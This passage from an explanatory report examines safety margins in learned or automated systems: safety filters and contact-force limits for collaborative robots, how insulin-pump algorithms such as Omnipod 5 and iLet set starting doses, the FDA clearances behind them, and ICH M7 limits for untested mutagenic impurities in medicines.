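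A conventional robot repeats a known path, so an engineer can check beforehand where it might trap someone. A learned controller may generate a path that nobody has checked. The force of an impact peaks before the robot can react, so stopping the robot when it detects contact doesn't solve the problem. The controller needs a safety filter that checks each movement before the robot makes it.

Thumm and colleagues built such a filter, called SARA shield. It works with energy, which is another way of expressing the force limit. At 280 N, the hand in the example stores 0.52 joules. This is also the kinetic energy of the 12 kg robot at 0.30 m/s, the speed limit for a clamped hand. In each control cycle, the shield goes through these steps:

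1. It turns the learned controller's action into an intended movement that lasts one time step.
2. It adds a failsafe movement, in which the robot brakes along the same path.
3. It computes all the space that the robot could occupy during both movements, and all the space that each part of the person's body could reach in that time. For the person it assumes a top speed, such as 1.6 m/s, and allows for errors and delays in the tracking. This is called reachability analysis.
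4. If the two spaces don't overlap, the movement is safe. If they do, the shield works out whether the contact could clamp the person.
5. It checks that the robot's kinetic energy would be below the threshold for that body part and that type of contact.
6. If the check succeeds, the robot makes the intended movement. If it fails, the robot makes the last failsafe movement that passed.

The robot starts at rest, which is safe, and makes an intended movement only if the shield has already verified a safe way to end it. Safety therefore does not depend on the reliability of the learned controller, which can output any action, including ones it has never produced before.

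The fourth step lets the shield allow higher speeds by distinguishing free contact from clamping. A filter that can't make this distinction has to treat every contact as clamping, which in the example would limit the robot to 0.30 m/s near a hand that was free to move aside. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which free contact caused serious skin injuries only at impact speeds 5 to 20 times higher than clamping did. In their own experiments, the robot's energy at contact stayed below the injury thresholds, and the robot performed significantly better than with earlier methods.

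The guarantee depends on a tracking system that locates the person with a known maximum error and delay. It also covers only the first impact, so the robot needs another mechanism to keep it from pressing on the person afterward.

A simpler rule in ISO's 2024 draft of the revised standard treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. Thumm and colleagues object that heavy robots can exceed the force limits even at that speed. By the formula above, a robot with an effective mass of more than about 17 kg moving at 0.25 m/s would exert more than 280 N on a clamped hand.

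### A control barrier function

A control barrier function is a filter that limits how fast a robot may close the remaining distance to danger. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses one for speed and separation monitoring, so the filter enforces a distance but does not limit contact force. The paper's controller was not learned, but other researchers have used barrier functions to correct learned controllers.

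Every two milliseconds, the system predicts the smallest distance *d* that would separate the robot and the person if the robot began an emergency stop at once. It assumes that the robot keeps its speed for a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the person's acceleration stays at its latest measured value. The barrier function is

*h* = *d* − *C*

where *C* is the minimum permitted distance, 0.25 m in the experiments. As long as *h* is positive, the robot can still stop in time. The system then looks for the joint accelerations that serve the task best while satisfying

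d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The constant γ sets how fast the robot may approach. At the value of 9.65 per second that Parma and colleagues used in their preferred version, *h* may shrink at up to 4.8 m/s when it is 0.5 m, at up to 0.97 m/s when it is 0.1 m, and not at all when it is zero.

The usual industrial method is much stricter, because it assumes that the person is always walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. A robot moving at 1 m/s needs 0.55 seconds and 0.35 m to stop, and in that time the person would cover 0.88 m. With the minimum distance of 0.25 m added, the robot may move at 1 m/s only when the person is at least 1.48 m away. (Following-distance rules for driverless cars use similar reasoning.)

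Parma and colleagues compared three controllers in simulated pick-and-place runs of 15,000 seconds, using recorded human movements:

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|---|
| Usual industrial method | 41 | 100% |
| Barrier function, robot free to leave its path | 994 | 63% |
| Barrier function, robot kept close to its path | 789 | 93% |

The robot with no restriction on its path finished the most laps but missed more than a third of its waypoints. If each lap is weighted by the share of waypoints reached, it completed the equivalent of 625 full laps, compared with 733 for the robot kept close to its path. Both figures are far above 41, but a missed waypoint in a factory could mean a part left behind.

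The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from predicting the person's movement, because the usual method also had to stay exactly on its path and wait, while the other two could steer around the person. The usual method averaged 15% of the planned speed, compared with 81% for the method that kept the robot close to its path. This roughly fivefold difference in speed isn't enough to explain the nineteenfold difference in laps.

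In tests on a real robot arm, the filter didn't always keep the minimum distance. When the person moved quickly towards the robot, *h* sometimes fell below zero while the robot was still approaching, because its motors couldn't reverse it instantly. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger *C*, which would reduce productivity somewhat. Their conclusion that the method "mathematically guarantees safety" holds only if people move as the prediction assumes.

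### Revising the limits

A safety filter enforces whatever limit its designer enters, even if that limit is wrong. ISO acknowledged in 2016 that its contact limits came from a restricted set of experiments and might change. Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer IFF ran three studies with a total of 112 volunteers to replace those provisional limits.

For clamping, the researchers used the same type of device as the Mainz study. For impacts, a pendulum struck the volunteer at gradually increasing speeds, up to 1.25 m/s, until the volunteer said "stop". Sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds kept people from tensing their muscles in advance. Behrens and Pliske put each person's threshold midway between the last painless impact and the first painful one.

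Pain thresholds for blunt impacts on the back of the non-dominant hand ranged from 46 to 584 N, with a median of 188 N and a 75th percentile of 253 N. A limit set at the 75th percentile is more than five times the force that hurt the most sensitive volunteer.

To check their method, the researchers also repeated the Mainz clamping tests on 11 people. The table gives the resulting limits for some of the body points:

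| Body point | Clamping pressure, Mainz (N/cm²) | Clamping pressure, Fraunhofer (N/cm²) | Clamping force, Fraunhofer (N) | Impact force, Fraunhofer (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 110 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Breastbone | 120 | 70 | 90 | 110 |
| Abdominal muscle | 140 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| Pelvic bone | 210 | 240 | 100 | 150 |
| Palm, non-dominant hand | 260 | 70 | 160 | 360 |
| Back of non-dominant hand | 190 | 180 | 140 | 250 |

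Fraunhofer's pressure limits were lower at 27 of the 28 points tested, often by more than half. Fraunhofer tested only 11 people, compared with 100 in the Mainz study, but other evidence supports the lower values. The two studies agreed much more closely on the force at which pain began, so the volunteers were probably about equally sensitive, and the difference probably came from how the pressure was measured or processed. A South Korean study completed in 2019 also got results similar to Fraunhofer's. If the Mainz values were right, the pressure limit for an impact would be lower than the limit for clamping at 18 of the 28 points, although people generally tolerate a brief load better than a sustained one. Behrens and Pliske recommend the lower values for future standards.

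The choice of pressure limit matters most for small contact areas. If a gripper clamps a palm and presses evenly on 1 cm² of it, the Mainz pressure limit would allow 260 N, so the lower force limit of 160 N applies. Fraunhofer's pressure limit would allow only 70 N.

Some limits for impact force would rise and others would fall. Fraunhofer found that the ratio of impact force to clamping force varied from 1.1 at the temple to 2.8 at a finger joint, so a factor of two is too high for some parts of the body and too low for others. Replacing the 280 N in the earlier example with Fraunhofer's 110 N for the breastbone would lower the speed limit for the chest from 0.58 to 0.23 m/s. Using its 410 N for the pad of the non-dominant forefinger would raise the speed limit for the hand from 1.35 to 1.98 m/s.

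Fraunhofer's limits may be somewhat low for people who are free to move. The 2024 trial found impact thresholds for the upper arm and thigh between ISO's limits and Fraunhofer's. It left the body parts free, whereas Fraunhofer strapped them down, and it used different contact surfaces. But its volunteers were all men aged 19 to 32, so their thresholds may not represent a mixed workforce.

ISO could have adopted new values when it revised ISO 10218-2, the part of the main standard that covers installing robots. DGUV says the latest version was meant to include verified limits and that the relevant committees have the new research. According to Zanella and colleagues, however, the 2025 edition kept the 2016 methods and limits unchanged, in an annex. The revision did change the meaning of "collaborative", which no longer describes a robot by itself. Engineers now have to design and validate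 each application as collaborative, since the same arm may be harmless with a padded gripper and dangerous with a blade.

New limits may come from a separate standard, ISO 15066-1, subtitled "Biomechanical thresholds and data". DIN's *Collaborative Safety*, the project entry at the German standards institute, gives a start date of 23 June 2025 and lists the 2016 specification as the predecessor. The planned title also covers contact with "moving machine parts", so the revised limits could eventually apply to machines other than robots.

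## Insulin dosing for a patient with no history

An insulin pump can harm a patient by stopping, which is rarely true of a robot arm. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so they must inject it or use a pump. Too much insulin makes blood glucose too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause a seizure, unconsciousness or death. Too little lets blood glucose rise too high (hyperglycaemia) and can cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

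Insulet's *About Automated Mode*, part of an early user guide for the company's Omnipod 5 pump, warns that the pump can deliver too much insulin if a faulty glucose sensor reads too high, or withhold insulin for too long if the sensor reads too low. A designer can't create a safety margin simply by choosing a smaller dose, because that increases the risk of giving too little insulin.

### Targets for time in range

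A continuous glucose monitor is a small sensor that people wear day and night. Doctors summarise its readings as the share of time that glucose spends within, below and above a range, usually 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L). According to *Time in range*, a review of this measure, an international consensus panel set these targets in 2019:

| Share of time | Most people with type 1 or type 2 diabetes | Frail or high-risk people |
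|---|---|---|
| Between 70 and 180 mg/dL | above 70% | above 50% |
| Below 70 mg/dL | under 4% | under 1% |
| Below 54 mg/dL | under 1% | no separate target |
| Above 180 mg/dL | under 25% | no separate target |

For frail people, the panel also wanted glucose below 250 mg/dL more than 90% of the time. The panel accepted about six times as much time above the range (25%, or six hours a day) as below it (4%, or 58 minutes a day).

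An older target, HbA1c, has a more direct link to harm. HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, and it reflects average glucose over two to three months. *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices*, from Japan, cites trials showing that an HbA1c below 7% reduces damage to small blood vessels. But HbA1c can't show how often someone's glucose falls too low, because it reflects only the average.

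### The first Pod

Omnipod 5 combines a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and a disposable pump, the Pod, which sticks to the skin for up to three days. Every five minutes, the algorithm predicts glucose an hour ahead and raises, lowers or pauses the insulin. The user picks a target glucose and still has to request a larger dose, called a bolus, for each meal. The device counts as a learned system because it fits its dosing to each user's insulin history, although its control logic is rule-based.

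The main quantity the Omnipod 5 algorithm learns is total daily insulin. Insulet's *The Omnipod 5 algorithm* explains that the algorithm treats about half of this total as background need, which Insulet calls the adaptive rate. Boluses should supply the other half.

A new user has no insulin history, so the algorithm estimates their total daily insulin from the basal programme, the background rates entered during setup. It also sets a lower maximum for delivery from the first Pod. After 48 hours of use and the first Pod change, it uses the insulin the user has received instead of the estimate, and it may then deliver up to four times the adaptive rate when glucose is high.

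Insulet's example is a man who needs 50 units a day. His adaptive rate is 25 units a day, or 1.04 units an hour, and the later ceiling is about 4.2 units an hour. At that ceiling, the pump could deliver his whole daily requirement in 12 hours. The ceiling alone would not protect him from an overdose, so he also depends on the hourly prediction and some fixed rules. The pump always pauses when the sensor reads below 60 mg/dL. If it receives no readings for 20 minutes, it delivers no more than the basal programme, but it doesn't stop completely because a long pause would be dangerous too.

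### When the starting figure is wrong

Suppose the clinic enters a basal programme of 15 units a day for this man, which is 30% of his total need. The algorithm assumes the programme is about half of the total, so it estimates his need at 30 units instead of 50. His first adaptive rate is then 0.63 units an hour, which is 40% too low. Insulet's *Switching Patients from Other Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems to Omnipod 5* gives the same 30% as its example of a starting programme that is too low, and warns that the system may take longer to adapt.

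A simplified model shows how the error could fade. It assumes that the pump delivers exactly its adaptive rate and that each new Pod uses only the previous Pod's history. If *T* is the current estimate of total daily insulin and *b* is the daily bolus total, the next estimate is *T*/2 + *b*. The table compares the low starting figure with a case where the clinic enters the right figure but the man takes only 10 units of boluses a day instead of 25.

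| Pod | Estimate after a low start, all boluses taken | Estimate after a correct start, most boluses missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 units | 50 units |
| 2 | 40 units | 35 units |
| 3 | 45 units | 27.5 units |
| 4 | 47.5 units | 23.8 units |

The error from the low start halves at each Pod change. But if he often forgets to bolus, the estimate moves towards 20 units, less than half of what he needs, because the algorithm measures the insulin he received rather than the insulin he needed. A vibration monitor has the same problem when it learns its baseline from a misaligned motor.

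The real algorithm behaves better than this model because it also responds to glucose. When missed boluses leave his glucose high, the pump delivers more than the adaptive rate, which raises the next estimate. The fourfold ceiling therefore helps the controller recover from an estimate that is too low. Recovery may still take a while because Insulet uses a weighted average that gives the most weight to the last four or five Pods, which cover up to 15 days of use.

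Starting too high is the more urgent problem. A basal programme of 35 units a day would give an estimate of 70 units and a first rate of 1.46 units an hour. Excess insulin can cause severe low glucose within hours, before the next Pod change can correct the estimate, so it makes sense to keep the maximum insulin delivery low while the estimate is least reliable. As a result, people who need a lot of insulin spend more time with high glucose.

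### Starting from body weight

Beta Bionics' iLet, whose dosing software the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2023) cleared for sale, needs even less information. Innolitics, a company that republishes FDA device records, lists the iLet's inputs as body mass, sensor glucose and simple meal announcements. The user does not enter basal rates or count carbohydrates.

*Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* gives a starting assumption of 0.6 units of insulin per kilogram of body weight per day, or 42 units a day for a 70 kg adult. The iLet then adapts to glucose patterns and past delivery. It also learns a separate dose for each type of meal, which the user announces as usual, more than usual or less than usual.

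Data from Omnipod 5's main trial suggest that 0.6 units per kilogram a day is close to the adult average but can be far off for an individual. Before the trial, adolescents and adults used an average of 0.61 units per kilogram a day, with a standard deviation of 0.22. At 70 kg, people one standard deviation below and above that average would need 27 and 58 units a day. The iLet's assumed 42 units would be about 54% too much for the first and 28% too little for the second. Children in the trial averaged 0.85 units per kilogram, so the iLet's assumption would usually be too low for them.

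Clinicians can also change the starting dose by entering a false weight. For U200 insulin, which is twice the normal concentration, the guidance recommends resetting the device to erase what it has learned and then entering half the person's weight.

*Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas* reviewed four trials, each with 90 to 324 participants and 13 weeks of follow-up. The iLet lowered HbA1c by about 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points compared with usual care, with minimal increases in hypoglycaemia. *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report, describes an extension study in which 90 people from a comparison group switched to the iLet. This may be the smallest trial in the review, which also had 90 participants, so the four trials may not be independent. The US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases and Beta Bionics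 funded the extension, and Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly provided insulin.

Children's National, a hospital that took part in the main trial, reports no statistically significant difference in severe hypoglycaemia between the iLet and usual care. The most common adverse event with the iLet was high glucose after a pump equipment problem, which better dosing software would not prevent.

### A neural network that copies an existing controller

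Researchers at the University of Virginia already had a controller that predicted glucose and calculated each insulin dose from a mathematical model. They built a neural-network version of it, with the original as the standard, so the network did not have to learn safe doses from scratch.

trials.co, a copy of the trial registry, describes a randomised crossover trial, in which each participant uses both systems. The university sponsored it, with NIDDK as a collaborator. Fifteen adults took part, according to University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds*. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* gives the time in range as 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with the original. Time below 70 mg/dL was about 2% with either, and the network needed one-sixth of the computation. A trial of 15 people could miss a moderate difference in safety,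 but the result supports the review's view that neural networks may for now make proven controllers more efficient without replacing them.

In 2025, *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* followed with a randomised crossover pilot in which six adults spent a week on their usual care and a week on a smaller network called AIDANET. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that the network took up 11 kilobytes instead of about 3,500. With the network and no meal announcements, glucose was in range 67.7% of the time and below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time.

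The researchers also compared the network's doses with those of the original algorithm. In 99% of cases the two differed by less than 0.0317 units. For the man in Insulet's example, whose background dose is 0.087 units every five minutes, a difference of that size would be more than a third of the dose. A controller that doses every five minutes gives 288 doses a day, so about three a day would fall outside the 99%. Most reassuringly, the doses never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin would do the most harm.

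Such a comparison can cover a huge number of doses without putting a patient at risk. But it shows only that the network behaves like the old controller, so it would miss any mistake the two share.

### The trials behind the first version

The FDA usually clears a new insulin controller by comparing it with one already on the market. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, reproduced in Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology*, compares the first version of the Omnipod 5 algorithm with Control-IQ. Control-IQ offered glucose targets from 112.5 to 160 mg/dL, and Omnipod 5 offered targets from 110 to 150 mg/dL, so Omnipod 5's lowest target was close to one that patients were already using.

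Insulet began with a cautious trial of 36 people. The first 16 spent two days under supervision in a hotel or rented house before they used the system at home. Only after all of them had finished the supervised stay could the other 20 start. Everyone spent about three days at each of the higher targets (130, 140 and 150 mg/dL), while staff received safety alerts remotely. (Operators of driverless cars also expand in stages.)

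The main trial, which Insulet funded, followed 240 people for 13 weeks. It had no control group, so the researchers compared each person's results with two weeks on their previous treatment. Time in range rose from 52.5% to 68.0% in children and from 64.7% to 73.9% in adolescents and adults. The median time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.0% to 1.1% in the older group and hardly changed in children.

Higher glucose targets came with fewer lows but less time in range. Children who chose 110 mg/dL spent 68.4% of the time in range and a median of 1.51% below 70 mg/dL. At 150 mg/dL, the figures were 53.3% and 0.12%. Only nine children used the highest target, for a total of 73 days. People also chose their own targets, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

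Three people had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning they needed someone else's help, and one had ketoacidosis. The investigators did not attribute the severe hypoglycaemia to the device. Even so, three events in about 60 person-years are compatible with a true rate from 1 to 15 per 100 person-years. The FDA concluded that the trial was too small to assess differences in such events, and it planned to order a study after the product went on sale.

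### Lowering the target without a new trial

In December 2025, the FDA cleared two changes to the Omnipod 5 algorithm. The lowest target glucose went from 110 to 100 mg/dL, and the alert for prolonged maximum or minimum delivery now comes after two hours instead of one. An Insulet executive said users had requested these two features most often, according to Patient Care Online's *FDA Clears Omnipod 5 Algorithm Updates, Adding 100 mg/dL Target Glucose Option*.

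Insulet ran a virtual trial instead of a new clinical study, according to the FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *Omnipod 5 algorithm* reproduces. The trial used 125 digital twins, which are simulated patients with type 1 diabetes that Insulet built from clinical data, including data from its main trial. Each twin went through 72 scenarios, which combined four starting glucose levels, three meal sizes, three strengths of insulin therapy and two delays before eating sugar to treat low glucose. Each scenario lasted 12 hours, so the whole virtual trial covered about 12 simulated years.

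Insulet also fitted a regression model to data from 32,332 real users at targets of 110, 120 and 130 mg/dL and extended it to 100. The two methods gave similar averages:

| Share of time | 110 mg/dL, real users | 100 mg/dL, simulated | 100 mg/dL, regression | Consensus target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 70 and 180 mg/dL | 63.4% | 65.9% | 66.3% | above 70% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | 35.1% | 32.3% | 32.0% | under 25% |
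| Below 70 mg/dL | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.7% | under 4% |
| Below 54 mg/dL | 0.3% | 0.5% | not reported | under 1% |

These figures reasonably support the lower target. The average real user was missing the consensus target for time in range but was well inside the limit for lows, so there was room to accept some more lows in exchange for more time in range. The simulated gain in time in range is 36 minutes a day.

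The agreement between the two methods is weaker support than it looks, because Insulet tuned the twins with data from real users of the same system. Insulet tested the twins by calibrating them at targets of 110 and 120 mg/dL and checking whether they reproduced real users' results at 130. Raising the target from 110 to 130 cut time below 70 mg/dL by 0.6 percentage points in the simulation and 0.4 in real users. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the twins exaggerate the target's effect on lows, which would be an error on the safe side. However, the test used a higher target than those used for calibration, while the clearance concerned a lower one, where lows are more common.

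Insulet's own comparison of targets gives a reason for caution here. The differences that it publishes between 100 mg/dL and each higher target imply the following changes for each step down:

| Change in target | Gain in time in range | Rise in time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 150 to 140 | 5.5 points | 0.0 points |
| 140 to 130 | 5.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 130 to 120 | 5.0 points | 0.1 points |
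| 120 to 110 | 2.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 110 to 100 (simulated) | 2.5 points | 0.4 points |

Each further reduction in the glucose target brings less benefit and more harm than the one before. So if the regression assumed a straight-line relationship between target and outcome, it would tend to underestimate lows at a target of 100 mg/dL.

The table also compares different people, who chose their targets for their own reasons. When Insulet followed 403 people with type 1 diabetes who lowered their target from 150 to 110, their median time in range rose by 11.8 points and their time below 70 rose by 0.23 points. The corresponding differences in the table are 18.3 and 0.5 points, so the table probably overstates both effects.

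People had already used lower targets with another automated system. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets* covers 8,604 of its users, who together spent more than 69,000 days at targets below 100 mg/dL. Those results would not transfer directly, because a target of 100 can lead to different doses in a different algorithm.

The change to the alert has less support. Under the old rule, the user had to confirm the reading with a blood glucose meter and switch to manual mode for at least five minutes. Now the user can acknowledge the alert and stay in automated mode. This avoids interrupting people whose glucose stays high, but the alert also helps catch a sensor that reads falsely high. With such a sensor, the man in the example could receive 8.3 units in two hours at the ceiling, compared with 4.2 units in one hour. The virtual trial did not vary sensor faults.

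All the twins had type 1 diabetes, but the clearance also covers adults with type 2, for whom the risk is probably smaller. In a trial of 305 people with type 2 diabetes, time below 70 mg/dL was only 0.2% both before and during use of Omnipod 5.

### A margin half the size of the limit

In the summary that accompanies the clearance letter from FDA (2025), Insulet concludes that the 100 mg/dL target is non-inferior to 110, meaning that its result is not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance. On its website, Insulet gives the margin for time below 70 mg/dL as 2 percentage points and the rise in that time as 0.4 points. The FDA's rounded averages differ by 0.3 points instead of 0.4, which rounding can explain.

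A rise of 0.4 percentage points is about six minutes a day. Insulet describes this to clinicians as "no meaningful impact", which is defensible for an average user who stays far below the 4% limit. But the rise is about a quarter of the starting 1.5%, and simulated time below 54 mg/dL rose from 0.3% to 0.5%.

The 2-point margin is generous. It is half the consensus limit of 4%, so the average time below 70 mg/dL could have more than doubled, from 1.5% to nearly 3.5%, and still passed. For frail people, whose limit is 1%, the permitted increase alone is twice the limit. Insulet's *2026 ADA Standards of Care* reports a 13-week trial of 188 people in which Omnipod 5 users spent 2.56% of the time below 70 mg/dL. A 2-point increase would have put that group's average over the 4% limit.

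The consensus limit also applies to individual patients, while the non-inferiority test uses averages. With the FDA's figures, someone 1.5 standard deviations above the average would spend 3.75% of their time below 70 mg/dL at the old target and 4.2% at the new one. A margin of 0.5 points would have fitted the consensus limit better, if the study was precise enough to test it. Clinicians can still choose a higher target for anyone who has too many lows.

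If each revision is compared only with the previous version, the allowed increases could also add up. Two revisions that each used the full margin would raise the average from 1.5% to 5.5%, just as resetting a vibration alarm's baseline every month lets its threshold rise as a bearing wears. A fixed limit, such as the consensus 4%, prevents this.

### The next version

Insulet did run a randomised trial for the next algorithm, Omnipod 6, which the FDA cleared in June 2026 (FDA, 2026). The algorithm accounts for the user's bolus habits when it sets the adaptive rate, so it addresses the problem of missed boluses. Neither this clearance nor the 2025 one included a plan for pre-agreed changes, according to the FDA and the 510(k) database.

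The STRIVE trial had 132 participants, 98 with type 1 diabetes and 34 with type 2. Each used Omnipod 5 for four weeks and Omnipod 6 for four weeks, in random order. Insulet's press release gives the targets as 110 mg/dL for Omnipod 5 and 100 mg/dL for Omnipod 6. Time in range for people aged 14 and over with type 1 diabetes was 73% with Omnipod 5 and 77% with Omnipod 6, and time below range met the test for non-inferiority.

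The algorithm and the target changed together, so the trial can't show what the lower target does in Omnipod 5. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis, but four weeks with 132 people is only about ten person-years. At the rate of severe hypoglycaemia in Omnipod 5's main trial, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no cases in that time.

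## Limits for untested impurities in medicines

Tablets contain traces of chemicals left over from manufacture or formed in storage. Patients gain nothing from these impurities, so a stricter limit does them no direct harm, whereas a smaller insulin dose can harm them. But if manufacturers can't meet the limit, they may have to stop selling the medicine.

Most impurities in medicines have never been tested to see whether they cause cancer. Manufacturers still set limits for them, using the M7 guideline from ICH, an international council of medicines regulators and drug companies. The current version, *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), covers impurities that may damage DNA and gives the arithmetic behind most of its margins.

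### Two predictions and a fixed dose

If an impurity has no test data, the manufacturer uses its chemical structure to predict the result of an Ames test. In that test, a laboratory takes bacteria that can't make a nutrient they need, exposes them to the impurity, and counts how many mutate back and start growing. ICH requires two kinds of prediction. One uses expert rules that link certain molecular fragments to DNA damage. The other uses a statistical model, which is a learned system fitted to past results. European Pharmaceutical Review's *ICH M7 Mutagenic impurities* gives the program Derek as an example of the first kind and Leadscope as an example of the second.

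If neither program raises an alert, the manufacturer can treat the impurity as ordinary and do no further testing. If there is a relevant alert, the manufacturer either keeps the impurity below a fixed dose, usually 1.5 micrograms a day, or runs the Ames test. A negative result overrides the alert. Experts may also review the predictions, which matters most when the two programs disagree.

The programs therefore determine only which rule applies. The guideline sets the dose, so an alert with 99% confidence leads to the same limit of 1.5 micrograms a day as one with 60%. After a false alarm, the manufacturer has to run a laboratory test or meet a tighter limit. A miss is more serious because the impurity is then treated as ordinary, and ICH asks for no further genetic testing of an ordinary impurity at up to 1 milligram a day, about 670 times the fixed dose.

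Using two programs reduces misses only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 15% of the chemicals that would fail the Ames test. If their misses are unrelated, about 2% of these chemicals will be missed by both. If both programs are based on the same old experiments, they may miss the same chemicals, and the share missed by both could be close to 15%. Using two programs also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 15% of harmless chemicals, again independently, about 28% will be flagged by at least one program.

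Even a perfect prediction of an Ames test result would repeat the test's errors. For nitrosamines, a group of potent carcinogens, European regulators accept Ames tests begun after August 2023 only if the laboratory follows an enhanced protocol.

### Default uncertainty factors

For most kinds of harm, toxicologists assume that a low enough dose causes no harm. To set a limit, they take the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and traditionally divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 5 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit is 0.05 mg/kg, or 2.5 mg a day for a 50 kg person.

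The factors of ten are defaults for differences that nobody has measured. Each covers both how much of the chemical reaches the tissue and how strongly the tissue reacts. If measurements show that people and rats clear the chemical equally fast, toxicologists can use that result in place of part of the rat-to-human factor. They keep the rest until someone has measured tissue sensitivity. Data can also increase a factor, for instance if some patients clear the chemical twenty times more slowly than the average person.

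The starting dose is uncertain too. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

ICH doesn't normally use this threshold method for chemicals that damage DNA, because even a tiny dose might cause a mutation. By default, it assumes that risk is proportional to dose, however small the dose. It allows the method when there is evidence of a practical threshold, for example because the body destroys the chemical before it reaches DNA.

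The choice between the two methods can matter more than the size of the factors. If a chemical's no-effect dose is a tenth of the dose that gives half the animals tumours, dividing the no-effect dose by 100 sets the limit at a thousandth of the tumour dose. The straight-line method divides the tumour dose by 50,000, so its limit is 50 times lower.

### The threshold of toxicological concern

The fixed dose of 1.5 micrograms a day is called the threshold of toxicological concern. It is meant to be an acceptably low dose of almost any DNA-damaging chemical that nobody has studied. Toxicologists derived it from chemicals known to cause cancer in animals, using the most sensitive species and organ for each one.

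ICH ties its limit of 1.5 micrograms a day to an added cancer risk of 1 in 100,000 for someone who takes the medicine every day for life. That is about 1 in 7 million a year, well below the 1 in a million annual risk of death that Britain's HSE treats as broadly acceptable. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists US lifetime risk limits for air pollutants of 1 in 10,000 for people living near a plant and 1 in a million for the general public, which are ten times higher and ten times lower than ICH's.

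ICH calls its own risk figure of one extra cancer case in 100,000 people "a highly hypothetical concept" and thinks the real increase is much smaller. Nobody could check the figure in patients, because more than one person in three develops cancer anyway and a study would need roughly 35 billion people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting so small an increase. Any evidence that changes these limits therefore has to come from animal studies, bacterial tests and chemistry.

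For shorter treatments, ICH assumes that only the total dose matters. A lifetime at 1.5 micrograms a day adds up to 38.3 milligrams, which a patient could in theory take over fewer days at the same risk. The actual limits are stricter than that for treatments of up to a year:

| Length of treatment | ICH limit (micrograms a day) | Limit if only total dose counted | Extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
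| Up to 1 month | 120 | 1,270 | about 11 times |
| 1 to 12 months | 20 | 100 | 5 times |
| 1 to 10 years | 10 | 10 | none |
| More than 10 years | 1.5 | 1.5 | none |

The third column uses the longest treatment in each row, with 70 years for the last. The limit can change abruptly between rows. For example, the 1.5 limit applies to someone treated for 11 years, although the total-dose calculation would allow about 9.5.

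The 2023 revision moved HIV medicines from the third row to the fourth because treatment had improved and patients now take them for longer. This lowered their default limit by 85% without any new evidence about the impurities.

### Calculating a limit from animal data

When an impurity has adequate cancer data of its own, the calculation starts from the TD50, the daily dose at which half the animals develop tumours. A risk of 1 in 2 is 50,000 times larger than a risk of 1 in 100,000, so on a straight line

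limit = TD50 / 50,000 × 50 kg

NDMA, the best-known nitrosamine, has a TD50 of 0.096 mg/kg a day. Dividing by 50,000 gives 1.92 nanograms per kilogram, and multiplying by a body weight of 50 kg gives 96 nanograms a day. Regulators use this limit, which is about a sixteenth of the default 1.5 micrograms.

The limit depends on choices that don't appear in the formula, such as which species' data to use. In ICH's example, ethylene oxide has a TD50 of 21.3 mg/kg in rats and 63.7 mg/kg in mice. ICH uses the rat figure, so the limit is 21.3 micrograms a day instead of 63.7.

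The limit also depends on the starting point on the curve. ICH also accepts the BMDL10, an estimate of the lowest dose that is 95% certain to cause tumours in no more than 10% of animals. Manufacturers divide this dose by 10,000. EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, says this method gives 145 to 215 nanograms a day for NDMA. It considers the BMDL10 the more complete estimate because it allows for uncertainty in the data. An industry body has an interest in higher limits, but the method comes from the ICH guideline, and the difference is at most about twofold.

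Data on related chemicals can also replace the default. Fifteen simple alkyl chlorides, which chemists often use to make drugs, have TD50s between 36 and 1,810 mg/kg a day. The formula would give even the most potent of them a limit of 36 micrograms a day. ICH allows untested members of the group 15 micrograms a day, which is ten times the default but still leaves a margin below 36.

### Nitrosamine limits since 2018

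ICH excludes nitrosamines from the 1.5 microgram default because some of them are far too potent for that limit. They became an urgent problem in June 2018, when a manufacturer reported the nitrosamine NDMA in valsartan, a blood-pressure medicine. *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025), the European Medicines Agency's account of its response, traces the NDMA to sodium nitrite, which manufacturers used to destroy a leftover reagent. A solvent that was also present could break down into the other ingredient needed to form NDMA.

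Animal data existed for NDMA but not for many other nitrosamines. For those, EMA introduced a class default of 18 nanograms a day in 2020, 83 times lower than the general default.

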